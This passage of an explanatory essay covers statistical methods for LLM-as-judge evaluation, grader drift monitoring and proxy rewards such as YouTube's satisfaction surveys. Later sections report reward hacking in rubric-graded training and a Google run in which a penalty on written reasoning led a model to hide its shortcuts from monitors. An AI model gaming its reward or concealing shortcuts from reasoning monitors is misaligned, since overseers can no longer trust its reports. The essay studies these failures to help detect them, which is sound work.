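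Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on human ratings of machine translations. They compared pairs of translation systems using 20 to 200 human-rated texts and 800 with only automatic scores. With GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, the automatic scores alone produced very narrow 95% intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

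Their results also favour giving both systems the same texts. Using separate texts raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. When both systems translate the same texts, the relevant correlation is between the systems' difference in human scores and their difference in automatic scores.

In 2018, before the idea had its current name, Arun Chaganty, Stephen Mussmann and Percy Liang combined automatic metrics with human judgments in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. An unbiased result still needs human labels, and how many it needs depends on how closely the metric follows human judgment.

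In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) say that gains from the tuned method are often small in practice. In their example, the predictions are high for both very high and very low true values, and the overall correlation is zero. The best λ is therefore zero, and the method reduces to the average of the human labels. Using the predictions only for the upper half of the range, where they rise with the true values, lowers the variance by up to 16%. The method could waste information in the same way when an LLM judge is useful on one kind of answer and misleading on another.

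With very few labels, even the confidence intervals are unreliable, because developers have to estimate λ and the variance from the same small sample. Martinon and colleagues recommend using the usual normal approximation only with at least 50 labels, and resampling methods with fewer.

### Random samples and laboratory timetables

A refinery's bias update also adds a measured error to an easily computed estimate, and some of the algebra is the same. In the debutaniser, adding the best fraction of the measured error left 1 − ρ² of the error variance, where ρ was the correlation between the sensor's errors at two times.

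Correction is harder in the plant, which usually bases it on the latest few samples and applies it to product it hasn't made yet. Prediction-powered inference averages the errors on many answers and applies the result to the pool those answers came from, so the errors don't need to persist from one sample to the next.

The correction works because the labelled answers are chosen at random. A laboratory that samples only during the day could miss an error that occurs only at night. If every answer has the same chance of selection, the judge's errors on the labelled answers differ from its errors on the rest only by chance. Developers can use the spread of the labelled errors to estimate how large that difference is likely to be, and so report an average score of 3.7 ± 0.1 instead of just 3.7. A bias update normally produces a corrected number without a margin of error.

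If developers chose which answers to label in order to find errors, as in envelope sampling, they can't use those labels in the formula without adjustment. If they know each answer's chance of selection, they can correct for the uneven selection by weighting each label by the inverse of that chance.

The correction applies only to the average. An answer that the judge scored two points too high keeps its wrong score.

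### Correcting a pass rate

Judges that return only pass or fail allow a different correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two rates:

- sensitivity: the share of good answers that the judge passes
- specificity: the share of bad answers that the judge fails

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.7, and the judge passes 60% of a model's answers. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge's pass rate p combines good answers it passed correctly and bad ones it passed by mistake:

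p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5.

The judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers, although only 500 are good. It passes 450 of the good answers and 150 of the 500 bad ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates to show that the bias can go either way. This judge overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above 75%. It also shrinks differences between models. A ten-point improvement in the true pass rate raises the judged pass rate by only six points, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.6.

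The correction scales those six points back up to ten, but it also scales up the random errors. Suppose people label 200 random answers to estimate the two rates, 100 of them turn out to be good, and the judge scores an unlimited number of others. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the corrected score a 95% margin of ±8.9 percentage points. Reporting the share of good answers among the 200 human labels alone gives ±6.9 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with the same labels and judge, gives ±5.5 points.

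The sensitivity and specificity formula does worst here because it doesn't use the fact that half of the labelled answers were good. Its advantage is that the labelled sample doesn't need to have the same proportion of good answers as the pool under test.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the two rates are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, but the 95% intervals for six models' win rates were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide on average.

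### When the graded model changes

Companies often calibrate a judge once and then use it on later models. The sensitivity and specificity correction can handle a change in the share of good answers, provided the judge's two rates stay the same. Suppose a new model gives good answers 80% of the time. The judge passes 78% of them all, and the correction returns the true 80%. Subtracting the ten-point error measured on the old model would give 68%.

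The formula gives a wrong estimate when bad answers become harder or easier to spot. Suppose instead that the new model also gives 50% good answers, but its mistakes are more plausible and the judge's specificity drops to 0.5. The judge now passes 70% of the answers. With the old rates, the formula estimates that 67% are good, a false improvement of 17 points. People need to label some of the new model's answers to discover that the specificity has changed.

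Changes of this kind are likely, because judges' scores depend on more than quality. Besides length and position biases, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) discusses a bias towards answers from the judge's own model family. It treats each bias as a calibration error within a group of answers and adjusts the judge's confidence for many groups at once. A new model that writes longer answers, or belongs to the judge's family, would change the mix of groups and hence the judge's overall sensitivity and specificity. Correcting each group separately would help only if each had enough labelled answers.

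### Thirty-three judges and the workers' own ratings

In October 2026, Lyu and Thompson tested how well LLM judges measure the quality of AI work in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*. They used an existing survey in which US workers rated AI responses from 1 to 9 on tasks from occupations in which the workers reported experience. A 7 meant the response needed no edits to be minimally sufficient, so Lyu and Thompson counted scores of 7 or more as acceptable.

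The survey contained 45,796 ratings, of which 4,501 were set aside for testing and compared with scores from 33 judges. Each judge was a different combination of model, instructions and fine-tuning, so many were closely related.

Workers found 61.1% of the test responses acceptable. The judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%:

| Judge | Average score minus workers' average | Share acceptable | Pairs in the same order as workers |
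|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | +1.21 | about 90% | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, several responses together | −0.65 | 51.0% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.91 | 97.9% | 50.7% |

The last column counts ties as half right, so guessing would score 50%. Opus and the first Qwen judge ordered responses equally well, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. Someone who chose between them by ranking accuracy would not learn that one accepts almost nothing and the other accepts almost everything.

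A small average error doesn't guarantee an accurate acceptance rate either. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were only 0.12 points too high on average, but they bunched around the threshold, and the model accepted 17 percentage points too many responses. Lyu and Thompson also repeatedly chose a judge using half the tasks and checked its acceptance rate on the other half. The average error was 10.5 percentage points when they chose by ranking accuracy, 17.3 when they chose by average score, and 5.8 when they chose by acceptance rate.

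Improving the ranking can make the averages less useful. The two Qwen judges in the table are the same fine-tuned model, but in the second set-up it saw worked examples and scored all the responses to a task together. This put more pairs in the right order, but the correlation between its average scores for each occupation and the workers' average scores fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The result held on a second set of tasks, with criteria that Lyu and Thompson had fixed in advance. One likely reason is that a judge comparing five responses gives high scores to the best of them, even if all five are poor. However, the drop was clear only in the fine-tuned versions of Qwen, and the averages were noisy.

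Lyu and Thompson then recalibrated the judges. They divided the tasks into five groups, used four to fit a curve that converted judge scores into expected worker ratings, and tested it on the fifth. This reduced the average error to at most 0.003 points for every judge with nearly complete scores. But ignoring the judge and predicting the average worker rating from the other four groups for every task did just as well. Removing a judge's average bias is therefore not evidence that the judge can tell good work from bad.

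The share of individual variation that a judge explains, R², is more informative. After calibration, the best judge had an R² of 0.085. At that level, the tuned method can reduce the standard error by at most

1 − √(1 − 0.085) = 4.3%.

Combined with the judge's scores, 200 worker ratings would estimate the average about as precisely as 219 worker ratings alone. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so if they were independent, the margin of error would shrink from ±0.27 to ±0.26 points. Giving the judge full weight raised the standard error to as much as 1.8 times that of the worker ratings alone.

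Part of the problem is noise in the ratings. Each response had only one rating, and no judge can predict whether a particular worker will be strict or lenient. The judges may therefore have captured more than 8.5% of the real differences in quality, even though R² was 0.085. But the low R² still limits how many ratings they can save, because the same noise determines how many ratings the evaluator needs.

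A more accurate judge could further reduce the number of human labels needed. But a judge that is no better than the model it grades can't cut that number by more than half, according to a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that Lyu and Thompson cite. Companies face this limit when they evaluate their strongest model, since they may have no better judge.

### Using the judge to choose the labels

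Judge scores can also improve the estimate when they are used to choose which answers humans label. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into ten bins by judge score and collected human labels from each bin in proportion to its size. They then averaged the human labels without using the judge scores to correct the result.

On human preference data, sampling that used the scores reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored them. Shuffling the scores among the answers eliminated the benefit.

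Once the bins were in place, even the best possible linear correction to the average, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. In practice, developers have to estimate the correction from the labels they bought, and the estimation error can cancel a gain that small.

This is because the tuned formula's correction is λ times the difference between the judge's averages on the unlabelled and labelled answers, and sampling evenly across the bins makes those averages nearly equal, leaving little to correct. Without bins, a linear correction reduced the squared error on the preference data by 5.5% to 38%, almost the same range as the bins alone. A company that has already collected labels at random should use the correction. One that hasn't started labelling can run the judge first, draw answers to label from the bins and report a weighted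 average of the human scores.

Very small samples need fewer bins. In one dataset with four task categories, ten bins per category made 40 groups. With 100 labels, 30 of those groups received only two labels each, and five bins per category worked better.

Taking more labels where the judge's scores suggest uncertainty can lower the error or raise it, as Liu and colleagues found on 19 question-answering systems. For one system it halved the squared error, because people's verdicts matched the judge's on every answer in the lowest-scoring bins and labels there were wasted. For another it raised the error by 72%. The judge's scores implied that the answers in the top bin were almost certainly good, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to five, but people rejected 23% of those answers. Proportional sampling misses some possible gains but doesn't rely on the judge's confidence.

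### Straight lines and flexible curves

A calibration curve shows the average human score for each judge score. A straight line can correct a judge whose scores are too close to the middle, which adding a constant to every score can't do, and a flexible curve can correct errors that vary along the scale. In prediction-powered inference, the choice of correction affects only the precision of the average. It matters more when someone uses the corrected scores individually or counts how many pass a threshold.

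The worker ratings show how applying a threshold to calibrated scores can misestimate the acceptance rate. After calibration, the best judge's scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, because a weak predictor's calibrated scores all lie near the average. That average was 6.97, just below the threshold of 7, so a tiny change in a score could change the verdict. Counting calibrated scores of 7 or more gave a typical error of 10.7 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less, although using the same constant probability throughout could also achieve this.

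*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight line with a flexible neural network for correcting a judge's scores, at two sample sizes. The target was GPT-4 scores from 1 to 5. Morandi simulated the judge by adding known errors to these scores, including an S-shaped distortion that no straight line can remove. The table gives results on 200 held-out answers, and its last column is the KL divergence between the corrected and target scores.

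| Correction | Labels | Error in the average | Typical error per answer | Mismatch in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Flexible | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Flexible | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Both methods removed most of the error in the average score with 100 labels. The straight line gained nothing from the other 1,400 labels because it has only a slope and a constant to estimate. The flexible method kept improving, and with 1,500 labels its error per answer was 11% lower than the line's.

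Morandi's evidence that the straight line is the better choice at around 100 labels is weak. It is mainly that the straight line matched the distribution more closely, but when Morandi repeated the straight-line fit with 50 random seeds, its mismatch at 100 labels averaged 0.060, slightly worse than the flexible method's 0.058. Morandi ran the flexible method with only one seed, so chance could account for the difference. The advantage of flexibility at 1,500 labels is more believable, but it depends on a distortion that Morandi added for the flexible method to find.

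The case for a flexible curve was weaker with real human preferences. Liu and colleagues also compared several calibration curves without score bins, using between 162 and 717 labels. A straight line reduced the squared error of the average by up to 38.4%, compared with up to 37.8% for a smooth rising curve and up to 35.2% for a rising step curve.

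## Watching a grader for drift while a model trains against it

A grader that is accurate when training begins can become inaccurate without changing, because the policy learns to write different answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) checked for this by recording the true correctness of all 25,600 answers their policy wrote in each main training run. The policy, a small model called Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics problems with an answer key. They used the key only to record correctness, and a judge without access to it assigned the rewards.

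The judge was a model with 26 billion parameters that returned a probability instead of text. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked it whether an answer's final result was correct. They put the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averaged the two probabilities to cancel any preference for the first option. They then converted the average, p, into a reward:

reward = σ(1.036 × log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556).

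The formula turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.36 and one of 0.9 into 0.85. It is meant to calibrate the reward, so that about 80% of answers with a reward of 0.8 are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two constants to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and froze them before training started.

Training with this reward raised the policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Using the answer key as the reward gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%.

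Throughout the run, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. A constant gap does no harm in training. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward would have risen relative to that share. For comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second judge, built on the same underlying model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities. Its rewards were 0.09 to 0.13 too low.

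An average gap can hide errors that cancel out, so the order of the scores matters too. The main judge scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time, and the second judge did so 94.3% of the time. These figures overstate how well both judges rank answers because they include pairs of answers to different problems, and easy problems tend to get high scores. When only one of the policy's eight answers to a problem was right, the main judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the second judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

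The judge was less accurate on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. The same frozen judge gave these answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. It now overestimated accuracy by 11 points, whereas it had previously underestimated it by 5. The original calibration labels covered problems of mixed difficulty, so checking the judge against them again would not have revealed the change.

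### What sparse checks would have seen

An answer key makes every sample checkable, but nobody has a key for clinical notes or advice. Suppose that experts grade a few randomly chosen answers instead, and that the difference between reward and grade has standard deviation σ. To detect a shift of δ in the average difference, using a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success, they need about

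n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ²/δ² labels.

For a shift of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the formula gives about 400 labels. Checking the mathematics judge would have required only 185. The mean squared difference between its rewards and the truth was 0.077, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.27. Expert grades of open-ended work are noisier than an answer key, so 0.4 is the safer assumption for such work. The formula treats the earlier average as known. If that average comes from another sample of the same size, each sample needs about 790 labels at a standard deviation of 0.4.

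With 200 labels spread over the whole main run, Agnihotri and Kapoor would have estimated the gap as −0.05, give or take 0.04. That would have suggested the judge was probably a little harsh, but it could not have ruled out a drift of a few hundredths. They also could not have told the two judges apart by ranking. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of the ranking figure is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.3-point difference between the judges.

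The failure on hard problems would have been much easier to find, because a shift of 0.16 takes only about 40 labels to detect, even with a standard deviation of 0.4.

Labels also have to arrive in time. At about 340 seconds a step, the 100-step run would last nine and a half hours, and the weekly deliveries Lambert describes would arrive after it finished. A developer can keep experts on call, pause the run, or save copies of the policy along the way and go back to an earlier one if the labels reveal a problem.

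Choosing carefully which answers to label can give a slightly better accuracy estimate from the same number of labels. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Sampling equal numbers from each group increased the error to 4.56 points because most answers fell into a few large groups.

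Using a second AI judge for the checks, with human labels only to correct its error rates, rarely reduced the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with a model under test. Even in the most favourable case, only six needed fewer labels than direct checking. On a second benchmark, which includes images, none did.

### False alarms and delay

A developer who tests ten separate batches of labels at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Separate tests also ignore the evidence from earlier batches, which the CUSUM alarm used in refineries carries forward.

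An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the trade-off. For a CUSUM tuned to a shift of δ,

average labels between false alarms = (2σ²/δ²) × (eˣ − x − 1)

average labels needed to detect the shift = (2σ²/δ²) × (e⁻ˣ + x − 1),

where x rises with the alarm limit. The table uses a shift of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and assumes that experts label four answers at each training step.

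| x | Labels between false alarms | Labels to detect the shift | Training steps to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 560 | 145 | 36 |
| 3 | 2,060 | 260 | 66 |
| 4 | 6,350 | 390 | 97 |
| 5 | 18,230 | 510 | 128 |

Raising the limit makes false alarms much rarer and lengthens the delay only moderately. But even with the settings in the second row, the alarm would sound only after two thirds of a 100-step run. Big shifts are faster to detect. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.16, with x = 5, would detect it after about 50 labels and raise a false alarm about once every 1,800 labels.

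Any CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Always-valid sequential tests limit the chance that this ever happens, however often the developer checks the results. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each label, the developer multiplies the score by the probability of the observed difference if the shift had happened, divided by its probability if nothing had changed. With no shift, the expected score stays at 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so setting the alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to 5%.

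If the shift is present from the first label, this test takes about 380 labels on average to detect it, close to the fixed test's 400. If the shift begins after 400 labels, the test needs about 780 more, because its balance shrinks before the judge shifts and must then recover. A CUSUM reacts faster because its total never falls below zero, so it is better for a judge used for months. The always-valid test suits runs where the main worry is that the judge was wrong for this policy from the start.

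A late alarm also does less harm in training than in a plant. If the model has not been released, a developer who can go back to a saved copy of the policy loses only computing time, and so can wait for stronger evidence.

### Policy, judge or human standard

An alarm shows that rewards and human grades no longer agree as they did, but it doesn't identify the cause, and each cause needs a different repair. The policy may be writing new kinds of answers, someone may have updated the judge, or people may be grading by a different standard.

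A developer can isolate changes in the judge with a fixed anchor set, a collection of human-graded outputs that the judge rescores at regular intervals. The outputs and grades stay the same, so a change in the scores must come from the judge, its instructions or the software that runs it. This check matters most to developers who use a judge through another company's service, since the company may replace the model behind it without telling them.

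Anchor sets can be small because each output's new score is compared with its own old score. If the differences between repeated scores of the same output have a standard deviation of 0.1, 25 outputs are enough to detect an average shift of 0.05. Detecting the change takes no new human labels, and the existing ones show whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one. The developer should first measure how much the results vary when nothing changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one saved copy of their policy twice and got 74.85% and 73.90%. The results differed because the software does not process batches of requests identically each time.

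An anchor set can't reveal that a policy has learned to exploit the judge, because the anchors are old outputs. The mathematics judge was frozen, so it would have given any anchor set practically the same scores even while it overrated answers to hard problems by 11 points. Only human grades of the policy's new answers could have exposed the error. To find out whether the human standard has changed, people have to regrade the anchors without seeing the earlier grades.

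| Cause | Judge re-scores the anchors | People re-grade the anchors | People grade new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy writes different answers | Same scores | Same grades | Gap between judge and people may change |
| Someone updated the judge | Scores change | Same grades | Gap may change |
| The human standard moved | Same scores | Grades change | Gap may change |

The table is reliable only if there is one cause at a time and the anchors cover the relevant kinds of answer. Short anchors won't reveal an update that affects only long answers, so developers need to add recent outputs to the anchors and score them before the next update.

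Developers can also build test cases instead of collecting old outputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) took a task with an exact checker, deliberately weakened the checker in different ways, and measured each version's error on generated cases before any training. Training against one version that accepted too many wrong answers gave the policy a lower true reward than training with the exact checker in every run. A second version with the same kind of fault lowered the true reward even more. Test cases that are wrong but look right can therefore help developers spot a harmful checker before training, at least for the faults that the test designers think of.

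### Reward hacking in rubric-graded training

When there is no answer key, the closest substitute for complete checking is a stronger, more expensive grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions, but the reward never included the panel's grades.

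Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check. They calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
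|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The percentages in the table somewhat exaggerate the growth of hacking because they are shares of new credits, which rise when real improvements become rarer, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same.

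The kinds of error hardly changed during training. The graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or were just on roughly the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. The consistency during training is encouraging for monitoring, because a sample from early in the run would already have contained examples of most of the errors that later became more common.

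Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the policy write an answer after seeing the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write that answer with and without the rubric. As training teaches the policy to meet the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities move closer together. In each of the four main runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak grader, the training reward was highest at or near the end of the run, so it gave no signal to stop earlier.

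Neither the panel's rubric scores nor this warning sign could detect what the rubric left out. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and few penalised errors or padding. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the strong medical grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A reference grader given the same instructions as the training grader will share any fault in them, however capable it is.

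The panel was also made up of AI models, though it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts tend to agree with each other. Each main configuration was trained only once.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did without a panel by building a known fault into the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise. Subtracting the bonus gave the clean score. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

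The policy learned to exploit the fault in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Hacking tended to start sooner if the feature was already as common in good answers as in bad ones. The odds of finding the feature were about equal in good and bad answers in the run where hacking started at step 68, but about half as high in good answers as in bad ones in the run where it started at step 478.

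A single check at step 100 would have been too early to catch four of the six, so the steady gap that Agnihotri and Kapoor reported over 100 steps is good evidence about that run but weak evidence about a longer one. The eventual damage could be large. A policy trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

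Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the starting point from the training log, which contained the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores but not the clean scores. Their agent compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it began. It found the change in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by a total of 120 steps. General coding agents also found all six but were less precise, with total errors between 198 and 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step on its own, missed three of the six, and seeing the scores didn't help them.

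The comparison covered only runs with hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The agent also worked backwards from logs that included the later, more obvious stages, which is easier than raising an alarm as the change begins. It could still save experts time by suggesting which answers to label, but the experts would have to judge those answers themselves, because a feature that has become more common isn't necessarily a fault. In the mathematics run, for example, answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but they grew just as much when the answer key supplied the reward.

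### Keeping checks out of the reward

Developers will be tempted to add a good check to the reward, which has both benefits and drawbacks. Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers are faulty, that a check catches 80% of the faulty ones, and that the reward overrates faulty answers so much that training multiplies their odds by 20.

- If the check stays out of the reward, training raises the faulty share to 69%. The check flags 55% of all answers, and the developer knows that something is badly wrong.
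- If the reward penalises flagged answers heavily enough to eliminate them, only the faults that the check misses survive. They grow from 2% of answers to 31%, and the check flags nothing.

The penalty more than halves the number of faults, but the developer can no longer see the remaining ones without a different check. Using a check to decide when to stop training, or to pick the best of a few saved policies, also favours faults the check misses, though far less than thousands of training updates do. Once experts' labels have been used to retrain a judge, they are no longer an independent test of it, and the developer needs fresh ones.

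Google published a real example in October 2026, in a passage of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this written reasoning. As training went on, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

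Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But if the total number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall. The penalised run was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

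## YouTube surveys and the April 2025 GPT-4o update: proxies in live products

Users of a public product supply far more feedback than a group of experts could, by clicking, continuing to watch, coming back the next day or pressing a thumbs-up button. Since 2011 YouTube has twice changed the signals it uses to recommend videos because the old ones were a poor guide to what viewers valued. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal from users to ChatGPT's training and withdrew the resulting model within days.

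### From clicks to star ratings

In early 2011, YouTube's engineers had set its recommendation system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but according to Business Insider, people often hopped from video to video instead of finishing long ones. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The title and thumbnail suggest footage of the match, but the video shows someone in a bedroom talking about it. The fan tries another video with the same result, and the system counts each click as a success.

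In March 2012, YouTube switched its suggested videos to optimising for watch time, and it did the same for search results later that year. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, its explanation at the time, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. But the system was now maximising watch time, so the increase was weak evidence that people were happier.

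By 2021 YouTube accepted that people can regret time spent watching, for example when they stay up late with random videos. It therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* puts the number of surveys at millions a month. Most views still have no rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube tests the model by comparing its predictions with survey answers kept out of the training data.

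This is very close to a soft sensor:

| Distillation column | YouTube |
|---|---|
| Product composition (the target) | How satisfied a viewer is with a video |
| Temperatures, pressures and flows | Viewing behaviour and facts about the video |
| Laboratory analysis | Star rating |
| Formula fitted to laboratory results | Model fitted to star ratings |
| Laboratory results kept for testing | Survey answers kept for testing |
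| Controller | Recommendation system |

However, the recommendation system, like a policy in training, maximises a score instead of holding a setpoint. It will therefore tend to favour videos that the model overrates, and a bias update can't correct that. New survey answers can still reveal drift as recommendations change, because they concern videos that people have recently watched. In its 2021 account, YouTube doesn't give the size of the prediction errors or the size at which it would stop using the model.

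### A reward based on predicted ratings

Google researchers give more detail about a system of this kind in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They analysed more than two million survey answers and found that people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently, so viewing behaviour alone was a poor substitute for asking them. The researchers don't name the platform, so their results are evidence about the method and not necessarily about YouTube.

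Only about one in several thousand engagement signals came with a rating. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict p, the probability that a viewer would give four or five stars, and used it in the reward:

reward = engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one video has p = 0.7 and would hold a viewer for 20 minutes, and another has p = 0.9 and would hold the viewer for 10. Multiplying minutes by p would give rewards of 14 and 9, so the longer, less satisfying video would win. With the threshold, the rewards are 0 and 9. In live tests, both methods reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the threshold significantly increased satisfying engagement.

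The researchers compared this reward with one based on engagement alone, in a live test that lasted over a month.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfying engagement, as predicted by a separate model | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement, as predicted by a separate model | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One-star and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
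| Dismissals of recommended items | −3.03% |

The effects are small, but the test changed only one of several components that propose videos for the final ranking. The top two rows are weaker evidence than they look because their ratings came from another satisfaction model, which could share the first one's errors. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are a more independent check because the satisfaction model did not use them. The team presented an earlier version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, at a workshop in 2021, so the test is older than its publication date suggests.

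### Who answers the survey

Unlike a refinery's laboratory, which can analyse every sample it receives, a platform gets no rating from viewers who ignore its survey. Google researchers Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) that about 98% of viewers on the platform they studied ignored the survey, and that response rates were higher where ratings were higher.

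This biases the reference measurement itself. Among people who answer, the odds of being satisfied are

true odds × (response rate of satisfied viewers/response rate of dissatisfied viewers).

Suppose half of all viewers are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1% of dissatisfied ones do. The overall response rate is 2%, and 75% of the answers come from satisfied viewers. Sending ten times as many surveys would reduce the random error but leave the figure at 75%.

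*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines non-response bias as the population mean minus the respondents' mean. If r is the response rate, this equals

(1 − r) × (non-respondents' mean − respondents' mean).

With r at 2%, the bias is almost as large as the difference between the two groups, and that difference can't be measured from the answers alone. If 75% of the 2% who answer are satisfied, the true share could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5%, depending on how many of the other 98% are satisfied.

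*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer ratings from a customer service's chat logs and concluded that most customers who gave no rating were probably dissatisfied, unlike those who did. The model had learned from customers who gave ratings, so its result for the others is an estimate rather than a measurement.

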